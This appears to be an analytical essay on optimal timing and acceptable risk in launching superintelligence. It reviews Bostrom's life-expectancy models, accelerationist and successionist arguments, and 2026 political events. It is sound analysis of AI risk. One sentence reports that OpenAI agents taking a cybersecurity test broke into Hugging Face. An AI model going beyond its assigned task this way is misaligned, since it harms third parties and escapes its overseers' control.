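In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it they will die within months, and success would give them many more years in better health. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because holding back isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people alive today will be dead within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. Superintelligence might cure every disease and reverse ageing.

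Bostrom's argument takes a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case people already alive. Extinction is then bad because it would kill eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations doesn't count. Bostrom explores what follows from this view without claiming that it is correct. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* also counted future people, and concluded that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely. The two papers reach such different conclusions mainly because only the earlier one counts future people.

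### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07 per cent, and if medicine could keep everyone's risk that low, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

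(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This is the earlier threshold formula with a G of 35, the value that actor C placed on success. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, G would be 1.5, as it was for actor B, and the limit would be 33 per cent.

Both figures are break-even points for life expectancy. In a reply to a reader under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97 per cent risk acceptable could be highly misleading, because the simple model leaves out so much. In the abstract, however, he writes that high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting", based on the paper's later, fuller models.

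The calculation also assumes that everyone receives the treatments. Another reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires did. The average person's life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, a gain that would justify almost no risk. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would share the benefits.

### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient might postpone surgery until a safer method is available. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the catastrophe probability by a fixed percentage every year, while people continue to die at a yearly rate m₀ of 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. After a successful launch, the death rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place as soon as the catastrophe probability p has fallen to

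p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Another year of waiting then lowers the risk by two percentage points. Over the same year 2.5 per cent of people die, but a launch would have saved only four-fifths of them, since it had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The delay therefore costs about two percentage points as well, and it is nearly time to launch.

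| Yearly safety progress | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When progress is slow, there is a stronger case for launching early because waiting does little to reduce the risk, even though the launch is then extremely dangerous. When progress is fast, a short wait removes most of the risk.

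The constant death rate in Bostrom's model makes short delays look more harmful than they are. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in the model. Most people alive today are young enough to live for decades more, so few of them would die during a delay of five or ten years. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months before launch. Using the actual death rate, and allowing for today's population to age, lengthens the wait to roughly a decade and lowers the probability of catastrophe at launch from 19 per cent to about 7.

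Progress in ordinary medicine would also mean that fewer people die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment certain to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. People could then wait 50 years with a smaller risk of dying than they now face in ten. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would greatly change his answer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but replied that it has been slow so far.

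### Impatience, better lives and extra years

The 97 per cent figure is based on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and even a modest discount rate greatly lowers the break-even risk. This table applies Bostrom's formulas to several discount rates. The waits assume a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year.

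| Discount rate | Break-even risk if the choice is now or never | Wait if later life is no better | Wait if later life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 61% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 44% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 32% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If superintelligence only makes life longer, most of the benefit comes after people would otherwise have died. Someone who discounts the future gives those years little weight and is reluctant to risk the next few decades for them, so discounting favours a later launch. If life also becomes twice as good, part of the benefit starts immediately, and the same person dislikes every year of delay. Discounting then favours an earlier launch, provided that safety research is making reasonable progress. If progress is only 1 per cent a year, discounting still favours a later one.

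Extra years may also matter less to people who already expect many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He represents this with a risk aversion (γ) of 0.26, a typical value in health economics. This value applies to years of life, so it can't be compared with the values of 1 to 3 that Jones used for consumption. Without discounting, it makes 1,400 years worth 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. With a 3 per cent discount rate and later life twice as good, it lengthens the wait in the table from 6.7 to 8.4 years, but the risk at launch is still about 21 per cent.

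A γ of 0.26 describes someone with a high tolerance for risk. With 40 years left, such a person would be indifferent between keeping them and a coin flip between immediate death and about 102 years. Describing people who would refuse that bet requires a higher γ, but at a γ of 1 or more, Bostrom's formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no benefit could justify any risk of it. The model therefore leaves out many of the more cautious people whose choices it might help to explain.

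### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use its abilities in their own work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about the first four months, then at 25 per cent for a year and at 5 per cent for the following five years. Nearly half of the risk disappears in the first 16 months. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best plan is to pause for those 16 months and launch when the risk is about 10 per cent.

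Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 20 per cent, and research before the system exists would reduce that risk by only 5 per cent a year. Without acceleration, the best plan is to launch after 5.8 years at a risk of 9.4 per cent. If developers could have the system immediately, they could pause for 16 months and launch at a risk of 10.5 per cent. People would have the benefits four and a half years sooner for roughly one extra percentage point of risk.

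Tests during the pause can help decide when to end it. In the scenario where the system already exists, periodic safety tests delay the launch by an average of 14 months and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The advice depends on the burst of safety progress happening and on developers being able to pause, and neither is certain. If the burst doesn't come, developers who hurried will have given up years of earlier research for nothing. As for pausing, Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, too short for a 16-month pause. A developer that hurried and then launched immediately would face the full 20 per cent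 risk.

Longer pauses would need government action, and Bostrom worries that a ban could become permanent, move the work into secret military programmes or leave it to less careful countries. Computing power might also build up during a ban, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the ban ended. For these reasons, he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Who gains from an early launch

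People who agree on the risk and on the rate of safety progress can still want different launch dates, because some of them would lose much more by waiting than others. Here is Bostrom's launch rule applied, without discounting, to people with different numbers of years left to live. The risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Person | Years left without AI | Highest risk at which to launch | Preferred wait |
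|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 2 | 82% | None |
| Old | 8 | 54% | None |
| Average | 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Young | 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

The real differences are probably larger, because the rule assumes a constant yearly risk of death. Healthy young people face almost no risk for decades and could wait much longer than the table suggests.

Present quality of life also affects how long someone should be willing to wait. With a 3 per cent discount rate, someone who expects life after the launch to be no better than now would wait 11.3 years, and someone who expects it to be ten times better would wait 4.1. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. Jones likewise found that poorer people should accept more risk, though he was considering extra consumption. Bostrom reports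 that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

These differences would matter even to a government that tried to serve everyone. If it gave extra weight to the worst-off, as some ethical theories recommend, it would choose an earlier launch. It would choose a much later one if it believed that a life is complete at around 70, since old people would then have little to gain and young people could lose decades. Bostrom rejects that belief. He argues that old people may see little point in many more years of illness and loneliness, but that superintelligence could restore their health. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

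Life expectancy is unlikely to explain why the people who run AI companies would hurry. A healthy, wealthy chief executive in their forties has about 40 years left and a comfortable life to lose. In Bostrom's model, such a person should wait several years if the risk is high and research is reducing it. They might hurry anyway because they think the risk is low, expect life to become far better or care about someone who is dying. Bostrom also mentions glory, profit and influence as private reasons to speed up superintelligence, and these don't depend on how long anyone lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is driven more by glory and ambition than by money. His main evidence is the heroic tone at the end of an essay Amodei wrote on AI risk, which is a weak basis for judging motives.

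Bostrom also considers the opposite danger, that the launch might never come. If the people who control deployment are always fairly young and healthy, each new group might prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent indefinite delay unless a single company or international body were in control.

### Why smaller groups take bigger gambles

An earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, shows how self-interest can raise the risk that an actor accepts even without any hope of longer life. In this 2021 model, humanity faces a constant yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, and aligned superintelligence would end that danger. Waiting makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to the other dangers for longer. With d as the yearly background risk and r as the rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is when the catastrophe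 probability reaches

p = d / (d + r)

If research cuts the probability of catastrophe by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should launch when that probability falls to about 1 per cent.

Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's. Many disasters would destroy a government or kill a person without ending the human race, so governments and individuals face a higher background risk than humanity does. A government that saw a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a catastrophe probability of about 9 per cent. A person with a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying would launch at 19 per cent, almost exactly as in Bostrom's model. Both could agree with an actor concerned about humanity's survival on every danger and on the pace of research,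 and still accept different levels of risk.

Binder adds that sharing safety techniques could therefore increase the risk to humanity. Suppose a new technique lowers the probability of catastrophe from 12 per cent to 8. The government above would now launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait. But without the technique, the same government would have launched about three years later, when the probability had fallen to 9 per cent. The technique does harm only if someone would have used those years to restrain the government or to make the system much safer.

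### Future people, children and consent

Many critics reject the person-affecting view itself. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called the view sociopathic as a basis for decisions about everyone, and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. The objection is strongest against the simplest model, in which a 5 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify going ahead. With a 3 per cent discount rate, success would have to be more likely than not. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately is useful.

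Some people think that concern for future generations already has too much influence. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also argues against *Astronomical Waste*, and opposes giving extinction risk extraordinary moral weight that other risks don't have. In the forum discussion, a defender of Bostrom's approach cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Bostrom observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

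Even a little concern for future generations changes the result considerably. Another reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the launch moved from 8 months to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent. A modest sacrifice reduces the risk so much because people who expect to live for a thousand years lose little by waiting another ten.

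The researcher Jan Kulveit argued in the same discussion that Bostrom's calculation omits much of what people alive today want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that he had considered family ties. Older people may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents, and he expects these effects to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only people already alive, while he also cares about future people. Bostrom accepts that a wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he left for future work.

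Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would take anything like these risks. He imagines asking someone what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd rather than answer 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He offers no survey to support this, and the Bryson Gillette survey does not settle whether he is right.

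The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Häggström again calls for collective consent, this time from a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. When Kulveit complained that the analysis has a planner make the patient's decision, Bostrom replied that working out the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it. He added that the decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he is more interested in how people might influence it.

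Both critics expect others to use the paper as an argument for speed, despite its qualifications. In February 2026, the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The abstract mentions the person-affecting view, but the surgery comparison is easier to remember. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper this way, and said he has no particular talent for staying on message.

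## Accelerationism: treating faster progress as worth its dangers

Bostrom's case for an early launch depends on several conditions, such as how fast safety research advances, whereas accelerationists want AI to progress faster as a general rule. Some accelerationists think the danger is small, while others accept that it may be large but would proceed anyway. Only the second group disagrees with cautious people about values.

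Suppose one accelerationist shares actor A's values and puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and another shares B's values and puts it at 10 per cent. Both want to go ahead. If new research persuaded both that the risk was 20 per cent, the first would want to stop, but the second would still want to go ahead. Accelerationist writers rarely give a probability, and some move between denying the danger and accepting it, so readers often have to guess which view a passage is based on.

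### The thermodynamic argument

The best-known accelerationist movement is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members have done much to raise concern about AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who now runs a computer-chip company, set out e/acc's principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). He wrote it under the name Beff Jezos, with an anonymous co-author called bayeslord.

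Verdon and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. When matter keeps receiving energy from an outside source, as Earth does from the sun, it may rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, waste heat). Life does this well because it copies itself, and intelligence helps living things find more energy. They see companies and states as larger organisms that do the same, and capitalism as a form of intelligence. They want people to follow the "will of the universe" by helping to speed up this process.

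The physics supports less than this. England's theory builds on a result that compares a process with its exact reverse. In surroundings at temperature T,

probability of a path / probability of the reverse path = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat that the path releases and k is a constant of nature. A path that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, so changes that release a lot of heat are hard to undo. But the formula doesn't compare one forward path with another, and the path that releases the most heat may be one that matter almost never takes. Diamond would release energy by turning into graphite, yet diamonds last for billions of years because the change is so slow. An argument for acceleration needs a claim about speed, and the formula doesn't contain one.

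Giving off heat doesn't single out intelligence either. In Lex Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), a podcast interview, Verdon points out that people produce heat far more efficiently than a rock of similar mass. But a kilogram of burning wood gives off thousands of times as much heat per second as a kilogram of human being, though the fire soon burns out. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu for the podcast Manifold, Verdon judged a life form by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. That is a better measure of progress, but because it includes how long life lasts, it also makes anything that might end civilisation look very bad.

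### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the universe did favour intelligence, people would still need a reason to want what it favours. A reader of the founders' notes made this point with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body should feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that doesn't give the woman a reason to forgo treatment.

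Verdon's main reply is that physics gives morality a less biased foundation than human feelings do. He told Hsu that pain is only a noisy signal that someone is less likely to survive or pass on their genes, so it would be better to aim at persistence directly. This may explain why pain evolved, but it doesn't show that pain matters only as a signal, since a toothache is bad even for someone in no danger of dying.

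He also argues that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". This gives people a reason to accelerate, but it comes from their wish to survive, not from thermodynamics. It also holds only if accelerating is the safer course, which his opponents dispute.

At other times Verdon says that nobody can stop progress anyway. But he also says he started the movement to prevent over-regulation, and that dwelling on AI doom makes it more likely. If beliefs and laws can change the outcome, physics doesn't determine it, and people still have to decide what they want.

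Critics also object that accelerationists should fear extinction more than anyone, because it would end progress. Verdon and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life, so they can answer that machines might continue that progress. They add that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identifies this claim as a crux, because if it is false, AI could displace humanity and leave nobody to experience what it built. The founders support the claim only by asserting that consciousness brings an evolutionary advantage. Still, Verdon isn't calling for human extinction, and he told Hsu that he hopes for a symbiosis in which AI helps people become healthier and more intelligent.

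Verdon came closest to knowingly accepting the risk when he rejected a compromise that Hsu said worried people might offer. They would welcome every kind of experiment as long as the chance of things going very badly for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because great successes come from the same unpredictable extremes as very bad outcomes. He cited the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness.

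Fisher's theorem applies only to a population in which some members fail and others replace them. Start-ups in San Francisco, Verdon's example, fit that description, but humanity has only one civilisation to experiment with. He also compares accelerationists to investors who take calculated risks and whose wealth compounds. An investor who staked everything each year at a 10 per cent risk of ruin would have only a 12 per cent chance of having any money left after 20 years.

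### Lives lost to slower AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists Verdon and bayeslord first among the "patron saints" of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he argues mainly from human welfare. He writes that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that growth has to come from technology. He expects societies that stop growing to fall into internal conflict and collapse. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its value. If that is right, slowing technology down mostly hurts people other than its creators.

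Andreessen believes that AI could prevent deaths from many causes, including car crashes and pandemics, so he calls deaths that happen because AI was held back "a form of murder". If he is right, the same standard should apply to people who release an AI that kills. Each percentage point of extinction risk also adds 80 million expected deaths, so his argument isn't decisive unless the risk is very small.

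Judging by his manifesto, Andreessen seems to disagree with cautious people mostly about facts. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, and promises to explain to people who have fallen for such ideas that their fears are "unwarranted". He also professes to believe in risk and in leaps into the unknown, but never says that extinction is a risk worth taking. Unlike Verdon and bayeslord, who look forward to intelligence leaving biology behind, he insists that people will always be the masters of their machines.

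His best example is nuclear power. He blames its slow spread on the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence that it is safe. Countries that gave up reactors often kept burning coal, so their caution also led to deaths from air pollution. The example is a good argument for accepting ordinary industrial risks, but it only weakly supports accepting a risk of extinction, because even a terrible reactor accident leaves survivors who can improve the next design.

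### Concentrated control as the greater danger

Verdon thinks the greatest danger from AI is a large gap in capability between one company or country and everyone else, because the stronger side could predict and dominate the weaker. He and Hsu argue that stopping dangerous AI everywhere would require a world government with power over every laboratory, and that this power would attract the people least fit to hold it. Verdon imagines such a government using its AI to manufacture consent until democracy is an illusion, and he told Hsu he "would rather die than let that outcome happen."

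Compton, in his memoir, made the opposite choice about Nazi rule. Verdon was speaking only of his own death, and added that he might move to Mars instead, so he may not want to risk everyone's life to prevent tyranny. Still, fear of tyranny can greatly raise the risk someone will accept. If actor A came to believe restraint had an even chance of ending in a tyranny as bad as extinction, the value of holding back would fall from 1 to 0.5. A's risk threshold would rise from 4.8 to 52 per cent, even though A cared no more about the benefits of AI than before.

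An even chance of tyranny seems high, and that estimate can be questioned whatever one's values are, even though how bad tyranny would be depends on them. States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, though imperfectly, without a world government. Verdon rejects the comparison because he thinks nuclear weapons only destroy, whereas intelligence creates order. That difference gives countries more reason to cheat on an AI agreement, as he expects China would, but it doesn't make tyranny the only way to enforce one.

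Faster progress could also concentrate power, since few companies can afford to train the strongest models. Verdon's remedy is to spread AI widely, through open-source models and a right to own computing power modelled on the US Second Amendment right to bear arms, so that people attacked with AI can defend themselves with better AI. This would help against a would-be dictator, provided that defence keeps up with attack, but it would help much less against an AI that nobody controls. Spreading AI also doesn't require faster progress, because governments could slow the development of the most advanced systems while existing ones spread.

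### What a delay would cost

Most of the benefits accelerationists hope for would survive a delay. A cure for ageing that arrived ten years late would come too late for many people, but fusion power and cities on Mars would be worth about as much ten years later. Verdon warns that a civilisation that stops advancing may one day lack the technology to deflect an asteroid. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting during a 50-year delay is about one in two million.

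Verdon's own measure of progress shows how much depends on the length of the delay. Hsu suggested capturing half of the Sun's energy as a goal, and Verdon agreed. That is about ten trillion times the energy humanity uses today. If energy use measures value and the choice is now or never, G is ten trillion, and almost any chance of success would justify going ahead. But the Sun will shine for about another five billion years, and a 50-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of that time. By the same measure, the delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the catastrophe probability by more than one in 100 million. (This assumes that catastrophe would end the growth in energy use. If AI replaced humanity and went on growing, the measure wouldn't register a loss.)

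The accelerationists' best reply is that a temporary pause could become permanent. Suppose a pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 5 per cent, and that permanent stagnation would be worth almost nothing compared with success. The pause is then worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 16 per cent. Bostrom also worries that a pause could become permanent. Neither Verdon nor Andreessen estimates how likely that is, although their case against a pause largely depends on it.

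### Funders and officials

In the Manifold interview, Verdon also named Andreessen and two other technology investors, Garry Tan and Balaji Srinivasan, among those who had adopted e/acc. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, reissued a discussion of the manifesto in January 2026 as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Verdon described Elon Musk's pitch for the rocket and AI company SpaceX as "straight up e/acc gospel". *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, by the critic Maréchal (2026), likewise links the pitch to a belief that building superintelligence quickly is a moral duty. But a company selling shares has good reason to promise fast growth, whatever its owner thinks about extinction.

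The investors' political statements are mostly about regulation. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They backed Donald Trump for president the same month. But in June 2026, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Masnick took this as a sign that the investors had wanted access and power all along. Verdon still approved of the administration's AI policy and blamed Anthropic for the withdrawal, because it had concentrated so much capability in one place.

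Hsu posted that interview on 2 July 2026. Later that month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Verdon had said that current AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival. But an AI without that interest can still do harm if it pursues a task recklessly enough.

Public concern rose sharply in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI. Trump responded on 14 September by calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and saying that AI destroying the world was another hoax (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). A week later he promised to speed up "super intelligence" (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).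 These statements don't show how much risk Trump would accept if he came to believe in it.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected over 10,000 online posts by accelerationists, many from accounts with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, the White House or industry-backed political groups. The posts mostly attacked the people warning about AI, calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Johnston, who is critical of the campaign, searched for accounts promoting these attacks, so the collection can't show how common such attacks were among accelerationists generally. Some posters argued that existing liability law could take the place of regulation. Liability can deter a company from causing ordinary harm, but nobody could sue after human extinction.

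Several leaders of AI companies have meanwhile moved towards caution. Johnston reports that Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called in November for laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each further step. A developer who wants less risk but fears falling behind by stopping alone would have reason to ask for such an agreement.

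## Successionism: accepting that AI might replace humanity

Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity, at least if the AI were worthy of the role. Cautious people and most accelerationists, by contrast, agree that human extinction would be a terrible loss, and disagree about what would justify risking it. Successionists may therefore accept a probability of catastrophe that others find intolerable, even if they care no more than others do about wealth or a longer life.

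### How a successor changes the calculation

The earlier examples gave extinction a value of 0, whatever came after it. Now let s be the value of a world in which AI has replaced humanity. Holding back is still worth 1 and success G. Going ahead then has an expected utility of

(1 − p)G + p × s

and the risk threshold rises from 1 − 1/G to

(G − 1) / (G − s)

Suppose two people agree that a new system has a 20 per cent chance of replacing humanity, and that success would be 10 per cent better than holding back. If holding back is worth 1, success is worth 1.1. The first person sees no value in a world without humans, so they value going ahead at 0.8 × 1.1, or 0.88, and hold back. The second thinks a worthy successor would be worth 0.8, which adds 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. That brings the total to 1.04, so they go ahead. The first person would go ahead only if the chance of replacement were below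 about 9 per cent, while the second would do so at anything below about 33 per cent.

The second person is assuming that any AI that replaced humanity would be worthy. If an unworthy one would be worth nothing, the result depends on how likely a worthy one is:

| Chance that the successor is worthy | Expected utility of going ahead | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 9% |
| 25% | 0.92 | 11% |
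| 50% | 0.96 | 14% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 100% | 1.04 | 33% |

With these values, the second person should go ahead only if they are more than 75 per cent sure that the successor would be worthy. The 0.8 is a preference, but the chance of a worthy successor is a belief about what AI will be like. Two people could agree on the probability of catastrophe and on how much a worthy successor matters, but still choose differently because only one expects AI to be conscious.

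Some successionists would put s higher. If s is 1, replacement is as good as holding back, so no probability of replacement is too high to accept. If s is greater than G, replacement is the best outcome, and lowering its probability would make the system less attractive.

### What humanity's end would take away

The value of s also depends on how humanity ends. Nearly everyone, including most people who would like humans to disappear, agrees that killing eight billion people would be terrible. They disagree about whether a world without humans would be bad. Some philosophers think the absence of humans wouldn't matter in itself, so if every couple freely chose not to have children, humanity could die out without anything bad happening. Others think extinction would also prevent everything people might still have enjoyed, made or discovered, and that this loss could be far worse than the deaths.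 A few think a world without humans would be better, because human life contains too much suffering or humans do so much harm to other species.

Successionists want something different from the last group, though the two may sound alike. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, points out that pessimists and radical environmentalists want a future with no creatures like humans, whereas successionists want machines to take humanity's place. A successionist can care a great deal about the art, knowledge and happiness that extinction would destroy, and hope that AI would provide more of them.

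Someone can also value an AI successor without wanting it to replace humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should protect humanity from extinction. But in case climate change or an incurable virus threatens to end humanity, they suggest preparing artificial heirs, which should at least be sentient or rational. They add that even an AI that wiped out humanity would carry forward much of what humans had been and done. Valuing a successor in this way puts s above 0 in the calculation, which raises the risk threshold a little, although Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial heirs only as a last resort.

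People can mean different things by "catastrophe" when they estimate the risk from AI. Lavazza and Vilaça cite Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that could destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically limit its potential. An AI built on Earth would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life, if it counts as life. Suppose two people think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will replace humanity, and an even chance that such an AI would be a worthy successor. One might count any replacement as an existential catastrophe and report a 20 per cent risk, while the other might count only replacement by an unworthy AI and report 10 per cent. They would seem to disagree about how likely these outcomes are, when they disagree only about which ones are catastrophes.

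### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

The best-known quarrel over successionism was between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which draws on a New York Times report, the two friends argued about the dangers of AI in front of other guests at a resort in California's Napa Valley, during Musk's 44th birthday celebrations in 2015. Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. The term comes from the debate over animals, in which a speciesist is someone who gives a creature's interests less weight merely because of its species. Musk replied that he was indeed "pro-human", as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

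Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of that insult. According to *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* (2026), he also testified that Page had called it "fine" for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived.

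Musk had reasons to make Page sound extreme. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and presented himself as the founder who had wanted to protect humanity from AI. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that Musk also acknowledged that his own AI company was run for profit, although he had argued that profit-seekers should be kept away from AI.

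The date is uncertain too. Fortune (2023) summarises an account by Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, in which the two men fought at a birthday party in 2013 over whether AI could replace humans. Shortly afterwards, Musk urged Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, not to let Google buy it. Google bought it in 2014, so if Isaacson is right, the friends had fallen out over AI before the Napa Valley party, and they may have had the same argument more than once.

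The accounts agree that Page objected to favouring humans, but they don't show whether he would have accepted human extinction. In Roytburg's report, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, so he may have expected humans to live in it. He could also have thought extinction too unlikely to worry about. Still, if Musk is right about why he helped to found OpenAI, their disagreement about the value of human survival added another company to the race.

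### Inevitable or acceptable

Some successionists think AI will replace humanity whatever anyone wants. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a four-step argument for this in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to either AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable.

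Sutton's argument is weaker than he made it sound. Countries don't need a shared view of how to run the world to agree on limits to AI, as they have with nuclear weapons. Intelligence also isn't the only source of power, since the cleverest people rarely govern countries. And none of the four steps implies that succession will come soon. If Sutton is right, holding back only delays succession, but a delay can be worth a lot. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren would lose almost nothing if succession came 200 years from now.

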